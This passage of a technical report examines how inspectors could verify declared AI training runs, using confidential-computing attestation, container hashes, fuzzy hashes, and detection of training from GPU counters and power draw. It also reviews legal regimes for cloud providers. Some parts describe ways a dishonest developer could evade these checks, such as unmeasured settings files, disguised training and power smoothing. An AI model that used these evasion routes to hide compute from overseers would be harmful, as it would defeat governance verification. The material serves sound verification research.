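4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with registered values.
5. If everything matches, the relying party releases something the job needs, usually a key for decrypting a model or data.

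A GPU produces a separate report. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company burns a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software. NVIDIA's verification service compares the report with reference values. These come from the builds of the driver and the GPU's firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service that distributes them. A successful check therefore identifies a genuine GPU with known firmware and a known driver, but not the user's program. Evidence about the program has to come from the VM on the processor.

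### What current servers can attest

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes software for attested containers. The software became generally available in May 2026 and runs on certain AMD EPYC and Intel Xeon processors. It supports H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, and a VM can use either one GPU or all the GPUs in a server. The next version adds the B300, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Support has grown quickly. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still listed a limit of one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM.

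A large training run uses many servers, and an inspector would have to establish that the reports from all of them came from the same run. A job on 400 servers with eight GPUs each would produce reports from 400 VMs and 3,200 GPUs. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list linking reports in this way as an open problem, because somebody might relay a report from one machine through another or substitute a component. NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs.

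Speed may be another obstacle. In August 2025, confidential mode was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Training jobs that span several servers commonly use it to exchange data, and without it the data takes a slower route through main memory.

### Registering an image before a declared run

Suppose a cloud customer declares that it will train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using nanoGPT on one server with eight GPUs. The provider could check the declaration like this:

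1. The customer builds a container image with PyTorch and nanoGPT, and submits its SHA-256 digest with the declaration.
2. A reviewer inspects the image and registers the digest. The reviewer also approves a policy that allows only this image and only the command `torchrun --nproc-per-node=8 train.py config/train_gpt2.py`, and registers the policy's hash and the expected measurement of the VM.
3. The processor measures the VM as it loads, and the software inside checks the policy against its hash.
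4. The VM downloads the image and refuses to start it if its digest differs from the one in the policy.
5. The verifier checks the reports from the processor and the eight GPUs. If they match the registered values, the provider connects the storage that holds the training data.

The processor measures the VM and signs the hash of a policy that names the container image. The measured VM enforces that policy. The processor never measures the image itself, so if any of these links is missing, the signed report no longer shows which image ran.

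NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires operators to register the VM image's digest before the system releases production keys. Operators must then check that the system refuses a modified VM image, a GPU that is not in confidential mode, and an attempt to run a command in a container from outside it.

NVIDIA and its partners designed this attestation system to protect customers from whoever runs the machines, for example when a hospital sends patient records to a cloud. Checking a customer's declaration uses the same signatures for a different purpose, so the reviewer, not the customer, has to control the registered values. The job must also need something that it gets only if attestation succeeds. A cloud provider can withhold storage until then, but a company that trains on its own machines with its own data needs nothing from the inspector. A failed attestation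 there would leave a gap in the records but wouldn't stop the job.

The table shows what happens if the customer changes something after registration but keeps the approved policy. If the customer also rewrites the policy to name the new image, the policy's hash no longer matches and the verifier rejects the report.

| Change | Image digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Job starts |
| Ordinary rebuild from the same source code | Usually different | Refused |
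| Reproducible rebuild from the same inputs | Same | Job starts |
| One corrected spelling in a comment in `train.py` | Different | Refused |
| New settings file on an unmeasured disk, which replaces the one in the image | Same | Job starts |

### Harmless rebuilds and reproducible ones

A container image consists of layers of files, and its digest is the hash of a list that includes each layer's hash. When the customer rebuilds the image a day later, the build tool normally records a new creation date. Files may also get new modification times, and the package installer may fetch a library version released overnight. Any of these changes produces a new digest, even if the training code is the same.

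The same problem affects hardware. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements that the verifier checks. Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the repair, so healthy GPUs failed attestation. NVIDIA issued an advisory telling customers that these failures did not indicate a security breach.

A reproducible build produces the same bytes whenever anyone runs it on the same inputs. To make a build reproducible, the developer fixes the version of every package, gives all files a standard timestamp, puts them in a fixed order, and removes details such as the name of the build directory. An ordinary rebuild then no longer causes a false alarm.

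Reproducible builds also help the reviewer, who can read the source code, build the image independently and compare digests. Without reproducible builds, the reviewer has to trust that the customer's image came from the source code the customer showed. However, some of NVIDIA's libraries come only as machine code, so the reviewer can pin their hashes but can't rebuild them. The GPU code that PyTorch compiles during a job isn't in the image.

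Even with reproducible builds, different versions of the source code produce different hashes, so a list of exact hashes needs a new entry for every version.

### Why tolerance weakens proof

A rule that accepts any file closely resembling an approved one, without review, will let through some harmful changes along with harmless ones. A fuzzy hash reflects how many bytes changed and where, not what the change does. In tests by Pagani and colleagues, some edits that replaced `<` with `<=` left an ssdeep score of 100. Such an edit could fix a bug or disable a limit on the size of a training run.

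The more changes a check ignores, the easier it is to hide a malicious one. Raising the similarity threshold reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because even a score of 100 doesn't prove that two files are identical. A matching exact hash does prove it for practical purposes, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the difference is a new timestamp or a backdoor.

The policy can accept any image with a valid digital signature from a particular key, rather than one exact digest, and NVIDIA's software supports this. The image can then change by any amount and still pass, but the check proves only who signed it. If the developer holds the key, the inspector learns nothing about the contents, although the developer can't easily deny having signed them. If an independent reviewer holds the key, someone has to examine every new version, which would be about two a day for the ICON user on LUMI.

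### Fuzzy hashes as an aid to the reviewer

Exact hashes could determine which software may run, while fuzzy hashes help the reviewer see how a new version relates to an old one. Suppose an updated image contains 60,000 files, of which 59,950 have the same SHA-256 hashes as before. The reviewer can set those aside and look at the other 50. If one of them is a compiled trainer whose symbol names score 95 against the approved version but whose raw bytes score 0, it is probably a new build of similar source code. The developer needs to explain any file that resembles nothing in the old image.

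If the developer may be dishonest, the reviewer shouldn't use fuzzy-hash scores to shorten the list of files to review, because the obvious place to hide a forbidden change is in a file that otherwise looks familiar. The scores can help the reviewer decide which files to check first and which old version to compare each one with. For Python scripts, a line-by-line comparison is more informative than any score.

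Fuzzy hashes might be more useful where the reviewer isn't allowed to see the files. The developer could run an approved hashing program inside the confidential VM, and the VM could bind the signatures to its attestation report. The reviewer would then know that the approved program had computed the signatures from the files, though somebody could still have altered the files to produce misleading signatures. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

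### Scripts and settings outside the image

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap for AI training. An image can pass every check and then read a different settings file from an unmeasured disk. In the nanoGPT example, changing three numbers gives a model with 104 times as many parameters, and the hashes of the VM, the policy and the image stay the same. A customer could replace `train.py` in the same way.

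Edgeless Systems lists several gaps in its confidential-container software, Contrast: it doesn't check the integrity of volumes other than the container's own file system, environment variables can be missing, and the host can leave out whole containers. NVIDIA treats environment variables and settings from the cluster's management software as untrusted unless the operator delivers them as sealed secrets. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns operators not to use the permissive default policy in production, and requires them at least to block commands from outside the container.

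A customer can put the script and settings into the image, but then even a small change to the learning rate requires a new digest. Red Hat (2026) describes another option, initdata, which is start-up data that becomes part of the attested state and can hold settings for a particular job. A third option is a small launcher in the approved image. It hashes the script, its imported modules, the settings, the starting parameters and the training data, and starts the job only if all match the declaration. Hashing 10 TB of data at 2 GB per second would take about 83 minutes, but splitting the work across many processor cores can shorten this.

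Attestation also normally happens once, at start-up, so the report doesn't change if the approved script later downloads and runs more code. NVIDIA lists flaws in the application among the threats that confidential computing does not address. An ordinary customer would want to fix such a flaw, but a dishonest one might leave it in deliberately, so the reviewer has to consider what the approved software could be made to do.

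None of this yet connects the finished model to the training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates confirming that a particular model came from specific code and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of the training and comparing a hash of the resulting parameters with that of the model in use. The hashes match only if the rerun reproduces every bit, but GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The developer would have to force a fixed order, or the verifier would have to accept small differences and again decide how large they can be.

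### Readiness, cost and confidentiality

Studies disagree about how soon these mechanisms could be ready, partly because they assume different adversaries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to four years for using a TEE to show that a developer trained, evaluated and deployed the same model. It describes the technology as very close to production-ready, but says it is uncertain whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is more cautious and rates attestation of AI workloads as still needing research and development before governments could rely on it. For inference, *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that companies could meet a requirement within two to three years by adapting existing systems.

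Ansari writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not support several GPUs at once, but NVIDIA's products now support this within a server. His concern about physical attacks still applies. NVIDIA regards most of them as out of scope and advises operators to keep the machines in secure data centres. That makes sense when a customer rents machines from a cloud company that guards the building, but it is much less reassuring when the inspector suspects the building's owner.

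*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a workshop of specialists that such hardware would need strong protection against tampering, possibly by states. Ansari thinks absolute protection is the wrong goal and proposes hardware that reveals tampering to inspectors, as the seals used in nuclear inspections do. Existing chips were not built to that standard. He cites an estimate that special governance functions on future chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

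Confidential mode seems to slow GPUs only modestly, at least for inference. When NVIDIA ran a large language model on B300 GPUs, the mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting transfers between processor and GPU and from starting each piece of GPU work. Training on one server might slow down as little, since it gives the GPU large pieces of work, but these figures can't be applied to training across many servers. Production use also requires a licence from NVIDIA, and the operator has to put every GPU in a server into confidential mode.

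Attestation can protect trade secrets because the inspector sees hashes instead of code. The inspector, an independent reviewer or an approved program inside the TEE still has to determine what each approved hash stands for. Hashes of short files can also reveal secrets. If an outsider knows everything in a settings file except the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the width, there might be 12.8 million plausible combinations (200 × 200 × 320). A laptop can hash them all within a minute or so to find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

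Even perfect attestation covers only the jobs that produce reports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an inspector could rule out significant hidden work in a data centre if nearly all of its significant workloads were verified. That requires knowing what every chip was doing, and it still misses chips at undeclared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's network traffic with a separate device that both sides trust, so that the inspector need not rely on reports from the AI chips.

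## Recognising AI training from power draw and hardware counters

The same files can train a model or run it, so even a perfectly attested hash may not show which a job is doing. The hardware behaves differently during training than during inference, because training includes steps that inference does not.

A training job repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the GPUs calculate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the errors. They then exchange these adjustments, called gradients, to keep all copies of the model the same, and the optimiser update applies them. Inference uses only forward passes. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three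 times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

| Step | Power | Memory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | High | Intermediate results build up | Little traffic |
| Backward pass | High, for longer | GPU uses and clears those results | Traffic may begin |
| Gradient exchange | Low while GPUs wait | Little change | Heavy traffic |
| Optimiser update | Lower than in the passes | GPU reads and rewrites the parameters | Little traffic |

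In practice the steps overlap, and a model too large for one GPU also causes traffic during the two passes.

The gradient exchange causes the biggest swings in power draw. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply for AI racks, an NVIDIA H100's draw falls by about 80 per cent almost instantly when it stops computing to communicate. The GPUs in a job wait for one another, so their drops coincide. The total draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

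Language model inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU spends much of the time waiting for data from memory. Prefill is harder to distinguish from training because it is much the same computation as training's forward pass.

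### Recognising scientific programs by their behaviour

Researchers first used such traces to recognise scientific programs. In *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) considered executables a poor guide because they differ so much from one build to the next. On Volta, a 52-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, they recorded 721 measurements of processor, memory and network use from every node every second. They reduced each measurement to 11 statistics, such as its mean and maximum, and used a random forest to classify jobs from these. They ran 11 scientific benchmarks, several cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker, and added six months of ordinary users' jobs. The classifier's F-score was above 95 per cent. It could also label a job "unknown", but it labelled jobs only after they had finished.

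Ates and colleagues tested an earlier method that used only power readings and found it insufficient for a diverse set of programs. One difficulty is that power traces from different servers are not consistently comparable.

Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021), in *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, recognised programs in part of the same data from a single measurement. For each node, they took the number of memory pages that programs had mapped, averaged it over the second minute of a job, rounded the result, and looked it up in a dictionary of past runs. The idea came from Shazam, which recognises songs from short recordings. On repeated runs of known programs, the F-score was again above 95 per cent, and the result was available two minutes into the job.

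The dictionary also shows how changing the input can alter a trace. With values rounded to two digits, the benchmark FT gives 6,000 on every node for all three of its input sizes. Another program, miniAMR, gives 7,800 for the first size, 8,000 for the second and 11,000 for the third, so a fourth size might not match any entry. For the third size, two of the four nodes also gave 10,000 in some runs, which the team attributes to measurement variation, possibly from system noise. Finer rounding separates similar programs better but is more sensitive to this noise. The method did worse when every test job had an unfamiliar input or ran an unfamiliar program.

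Two of the dictionary's four authors, Jakobsche and Ciorba, later turned to hashing executables. Others continued to work on power. Copos and Peisert's *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) aimed to recognise known programs on clusters from their power use, but did not consider users who deliberately avoid detection.

### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

Writing on AI governance sometimes cites an accuracy of 95 per cent for recognising AI training, but the figure comes from an experiment that did not test whether a job was training. The experiment is reported in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites that paper and describes the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten architectures. Ansari, citing *Governing Through the Cloud*, says that classifiers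 have reached 95 per cent in "identifying AI training across ten different model architectures".

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. The jobs trained neural networks from ten families, divided into 26 classes. Most of the networks processed images, and the only language models were BERT and DistilBERT. Seven sensors recorded each GPU's activity, memory use, temperature and power. The highest accuracy in identifying the type of network was 93 per cent, using one minute of sensor data from the middle of each job. Data from the first minute gave lower accuracy, perhaps because loading data produces similar readings for every network.

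Weiss and colleagues improved on this by using the whole job. They cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the mean or standard deviation of each sensor in every window, which raised the accuracy to 95 per cent or more. But every job in the data was a training job, so the result cannot show how well the method would separate training from inference, simulations or mining.

The split between training and test data may also have inflated the figure. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. The training set contained 15,584 of them, or 80 per cent, which suggests that Weiss and colleagues split the data by recording rather than by job. If so, recordings from the same job could have ended up in both the training and test sets, as programs from the same build did in the Basel experiment.

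Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power draw. Several experiments have since begun to fill both gaps.

### Three experiments on real GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari published the first of these experiments in June 2026, using counters that NVIDIA builds into its GPUs. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp instead used a sensor to measure the current in a GPU's power cable (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). In November, Kimpson used a similar sensor to check whether a GPU was doing the work its operator had declared (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*).

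| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Measured | Nine counters, once a second | Current, 10 million times a second | Current, 200,000 times a second |
| Data | 1,404 runs, 117 GPU-hours | 930 recordings of five seconds | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| Declared | Nothing | Nothing | Idling, prefill and decode with one model |
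| Held out | Whole runs, or a whole GPU model | Whole language models | One day of recordings |
| Result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | All 188 training episodes detected |

The counters cover a GPU's activity, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic with the rest of the computer. Reading them does not measurably slow a job. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier sorted 30-second windows into training and everything else, with a precision of 97.4 per cent and a recall of 98.9 per cent. The non-training work included language models with up to 671 billion parameters, physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. When the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Accuracy often fell below 50 per cent when they trained the classifier on one consumer GPU and tested it on a data-centre GPU,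 so an operator would need examples from varied hardware.

The classifier relies on how the readings change over time. Training tends to do a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves from memory, but a simpler rule based on that ratio could misclassify other jobs as training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of inference and similar work on an H100, and 101 of them had ratios within the range for training. Prefill and large batches of images were among the main causes of this overlap.

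Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor is a coil that clamps around the power cable. They recorded 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads that did not involve a language model. Repeating each run ten times gave 930 recordings. A classifier then labelled each recording as training, inference or other work. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. On language models it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, with a macro F1 of 0.955.

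The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the GPU draws less power than during the forward and backward passes, and the current varies more slowly. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20 kHz. Accuracy was still 95 per cent after the researchers cut the sampling rate to 38,000 readings a second, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

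Two features of the September data limit how far the 97 per cent figure generalises. The inference recordings contained only prefill. This made the test harder in one respect, because prefill is the phase most like training, but also less realistic, because a chat service spends much of its time generating text. The other workloads were mostly single operations, such as sorting or a Fourier transform, repeated in a loop. The experiment therefore does not show how the classifier would label a complete program such as GROMACS, which combines many operations.

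Kimpson's later re-test of the September method suggests that good results on unseen models may not carry over to another set-up. Kimpson rebuilt the classifier, trained it on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied it to new ones, also from an H200. One version labelled 2.4 per cent of prefill windows as training, and another, whose training data included disguised jobs, labelled all of them that way. Neither version labelled decode as training. The rebuilt classifier reached only 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings, so some of the errors may come from the reconstruction.

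### Comparing behaviour with a declaration

Kimpson's own detector, an isolation forest, learned only from declared work, so it needed no examples of AI training. An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees that separate unusual measurements from the rest in a few steps. Kimpson trained the detector on recordings of a GPU idling and running inference with a model of 168 million parameters. The threshold was set so that 5 per cent of the five-second windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it. To limit false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

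On the held-out day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson scored. They lasted from five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the other 141 are better evidence. The median detection delay for those 141 was three seconds.

The false-alarm rate is less certain. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only about 29 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but that is too little time to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU.

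An alarm means the GPU did something undeclared, which need not be training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time the GPU spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. The declaration also has to be complete. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged every window of prefill, although it was permitted. With a short reference recorded on one day, the detector flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days, so an inspector should record over several days.

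The inspector also has to control what runs during those recordings. If the reference includes undeclared training, the monitor can later miss training while raising no false alarms. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor periodically with known training jobs. These jobs should resemble the permitted work as closely as possible, because a faulty monitor may still detect obvious training.

An operator who uses a classifier like the one from June would also get false alarms. In that experiment, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of windows that contained no training. With 120 windows of 30 seconds in an hour, a GPU that was not training would get three or four false flags an hour if the errors were spread evenly. The errors probably cluster in particular jobs, which would give staff fewer cases to examine, but they could end up questioning the same honest users repeatedly.

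All three experiments included training that the researchers had disguised. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 92.2 per cent accuracy on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but its accuracy fell to 43 per cent in the worst case. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the four disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, and at least 98 per cent with an extra rule designed for that disguise. Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of disguised windows, but these came from the data used to develop the detector, and the disguises were not adjusted in response to it.

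### From one GPU to a cluster

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight, all in one server, and found training on several GPUs easier to recognise than training on one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, give two reasons why a single GPU represents a cluster poorly. First, it doesn't exchange gradients with other GPUs, so its power draw barely dips. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training cycle changed the power draw by only a few watts. Second, the GPU's own sensor measures one card, while a meter on the building's supply measures all of them, mixed with other loads.

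More GPUs can make the pattern easier to see. If the power draw of N GPUs rises and falls together, the total swing grows in proportion to N, while independent fluctuations partly cancel and grow only as the square root of N. With 10,000 GPUs, the common swing is 10,000 times that of one GPU, but the independent fluctuations are only about 100 times as large.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility, so they simulated one in which the main training run used nine tenths of the power used for AI. Their detector looks for a repeated cycle in five minutes of meter readings and follows it when it speeds up or slows down. Real cycles drift because one slow GPU or a congested network delays every iteration. The detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows in which the facility ran only inference. Slight drift reduced the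 detection rate of a method that looks for a fixed rhythm from 98 to 59 per cent. After a simulated day, the new detector still missed 13 per cent of the most effectively disguised runs.

An ordinary meter might be enough, provided it doesn't average its readings for too long. If the cycle repeats f times a second and each reading is an average over τ seconds, the share of the main swing that remains is

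|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

If power draw rises and falls once a second, averaging it over half a second leaves 64 per cent of the swing. Averaging over a full second removes the swing entirely, because the highs and lows of a complete cycle cancel. In the simulation, where cycle length varied between runs, one-second averages reduced detection to 32 per cent. The meter also had to take at least two readings a second, so a billing meter that stores one average every 15 minutes would be no use.

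Many facilities may smooth the swings in power draw anyway, because large swings can destabilise the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that steadies power draw by adding work during the low phases. EasyRider spreads sudden changes in power draw at the rack over thirty seconds or more, far longer than a typical training cycle. An inspector would therefore need to know what smoothing a site uses and, if possible, measure power on the GPUs' side of it.

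Some inference could also set off the detector. Servers that only read prompts, or that work through a large batch of stored questions, may repeat a cycle much like that of training. The detector would also find any fine-tuning or small training jobs that a site has permission to run. Judging the size of these jobs is harder than detecting them, because power draw alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation took place, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

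### Behaviour compared with executable hashes

The table sets the two kinds of evidence side by side for an honest job.

| Question | Hash of the executable | Counters or power |
|---|---|---|
| Does it identify the program? | Yes, if a similar build is on file and has its symbol names | Only from a small set of known programs |
| Does it separate training from inference? | No, if both use the same executable | Yes, with 97 to 98% accuracy on single machines |
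| Does it cope with custom code? | At best, it labels the code "unknown" | Probably, if the code trains in the usual steps |
| Does it survive a change of input? | Yes | Partly |
| What access does it need? | Permission to read the file | Software on the machine, or a sensor on its power supply |

An executable's hash doesn't change with the program's input, so it can't distinguish training from inference, because the choice between them is also an input. Telemetry can detect that choice, but it also picks up harmless differences in input, as miniAMR's values show.

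Telemetry plausibly has an advantage for custom code, but this has been tested less well than one might assume from the 97 per cent figure. Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole language models, but a new model can run under the same training code as the old ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a classifier recognises a trainer written without PyTorch, such as *llm.c*. Such a trainer's power trace should show the same steps, though their timing may differ.

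The last row also involves trust, because anyone who controls the machine's software can falsify its counters. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs attested readings if the machine's owner is under suspicion. An inspector's own sensor on the cable avoids that problem but requires physical access to the site and protection against tampering. The sensor doesn't need access to the model, code or data, so a company with secrets to protect can accept it more easily.

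### Using both kinds of evidence

No published test seems to combine executable hashes with telemetry on the same jobs. The fingerprint dictionary paper presents the two methods as alternatives. It cites the K computer team's work on job scripts and executables as one way to classify programs, and offers resource use as another.

That Japanese work suggests a way to combine them. An operator can use static information to find similar past jobs and estimate a new job's power use before it starts, and could then compare the estimate with the measured power. If a file matches a known molecular simulation but the GPUs behave as they do in training, the operator has a reason to ask the user about the job. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest using customers' declarations as a reference point for classifying their work.

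Combining hashes with telemetry might also reduce false alarms. Suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are undeclared training runs, and a telemetry classifier makes one decision per job with the error rates from June. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 30 honest jobs. If 20 of those 30 match the hashes of ordinary simulation programs, staff could check the other 20 or so flagged jobs first. They shouldn't dismiss the 20 matches altogether, because somebody could have added a training routine to a familiar program.

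The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and the gain could be smaller because hashes and telemetry may fail on the same jobs, such as those that run new programs a research group has written for its own use. To measure the gain, researchers would need to collect both kinds of evidence from the same jobs, hold out whole programs and users for testing, and compare each method alone with the combination. SIREN already collects hashes on LUMI, and reading GPU counters adds almost no overhead, so a research centre could run such a test with existing tools.

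## Checking declared training runs at a research centre, a cloud provider and a treaty site

Users of a research centre seldom have much reason to deceive it, so the centre can act on evidence that an arms-control inspector would have to reject. The table compares a public research centre, a cloud provider with legal duties, and a site that inspectors visit under an international agreement on AI.

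| | Research centre | Cloud provider | Treaty site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Research group | Customer to provider, developer to regulator | Company or government |
| What they declare | Scientific purpose | Identity and, in the EU, the size of large runs | Every large use of AI chips |
| Who checks | The centre's staff | Provider and regulator | International inspectors |
| Checker's access | Full control of the machines | Control of the host, seldom of the customer's files | Whatever the agreement grants |
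| Reason to mislead | Usually little | Strong for a few customers | Possibly a state's strategic advantage |
| Costlier error | Accusing an honest user | Lost customers for the provider, missed runs for the regulator | Missing a prohibited run |

The laws and proposals discussed below rely on the customer's identity, the amount of computation, measurements of the chips or inspection of the code itself. None of them uses hashes of executables to determine what a job is, and no others seem to.

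### A research centre that enforces allocations

LUMI, which belongs to the European Union's joint supercomputing programme EuroHPC, can suspend an account when there is good reason to suspect a breach of its terms. An unfamiliar hash alone is hardly a good reason. A wrongful suspension could set a doctoral student back by weeks, while the centre usually loses some computing time if it misses a breach.

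The centre controls the operating system, so it can collect hashes without the user's help. It could use them like this:

1. When staff grant an allocation, they list the programs that the research plan implies and those the group has run before.
2. A monitor records an exact and a fuzzy hash of each new executable the project runs.
3. The monitor ignores exact copies of files that staff have already cleared.
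4. It logs files that closely resemble an expected program, but doesn't alert anyone.
5. It ranks the remaining files by the computing time they have used, and staff ask about those at the top.

Suppose a malaria project runs 30 new executables in a month. Twenty-two resemble OpenMalaria and eight resemble nothing on the list. Six of those eight used less than ten node-hours each, one used 900 and one used 14,000. Staff then need to email the project about only those last two, instead of all thirty. This check would miss a mining routine hidden inside OpenMalaria, but a centre can probably accept that risk, since few of its users would try this.

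The method is much less useful for the centre's AI projects. If a group has 50,000 GPU-hours to train a speech model and uses them to run a chatbot for a company, the executable may well be the same for both jobs. Staff would learn more from the imported packages and GPU counters. They also have access to the training script and could read it, though many users would object.

### What US and EU law asks of a cloud provider

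The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer, not the company that rents out the chips, must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Regulators rely on the developer's own figure for computation, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check it.

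The United States also had a federal threshold until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud companies with clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network links above 100 Gbit/s, and it called for identity checks on foreign customers. Of the three threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* compared in September 2026, only the EU's was in force, since the British one had no statutory basis.

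US export controls now do more than thresholds to make providers examine their customers, but they focus on who the customer is. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), changed the licensing policy for certain chip exports to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS a list of intended cloud users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is. They must also verify identity checks and limits on transferring model weights.

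A newer rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

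To apply that test, a provider has to know who owns the customer and how much compute the customer gets. A weather forecast and a language model count the same under the test, so it doesn't require the provider to know what the customer is computing.

An earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closer to covering the purpose of a training job. Cloud providers were in some cases supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export the trained model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements of that rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The older licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever they operate, remains in force.

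An executable's hash helps with none of these duties. It doesn't identify the customer's parent company or measure the amount of computation. It also misses several methods *Beyond Training* describes for staying below a training threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model or reusing parts of one, because the starting parameters are not in the executable.

### What a provider already knows

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers can do much of the checking with data they already hold. Providers record the type and number of chips, hours of use, network layout, power draw and network traffic, mostly to bill customers and detect fraud. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues rate the use of such records for oversight as "highly feasible".

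Billing records can settle many cases without any classifier. An NVIDIA H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days can therefore carry out no more than

1,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, but the total would still be below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The provider can therefore rule out a run above the threshold on these chips without knowing anything about the software. A customer with 5,000 chips could reach 1.3 × 10^25 in the same time. The provider would then need to find out whether the chips are training a model, serving one or simulating the climate.

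Power readings and GPU counters are better than file hashes for checking declared training runs, partly because users have less control over them. Rahman and Tajdari describe a cloud customer who controls the software inside the rented machine but not the host's operating system or the hardware. The customer can rename, rebuild or strip an executable, but can't easily change what the host measures. If the customer uses confidential computing, the provider can't read the files at all.

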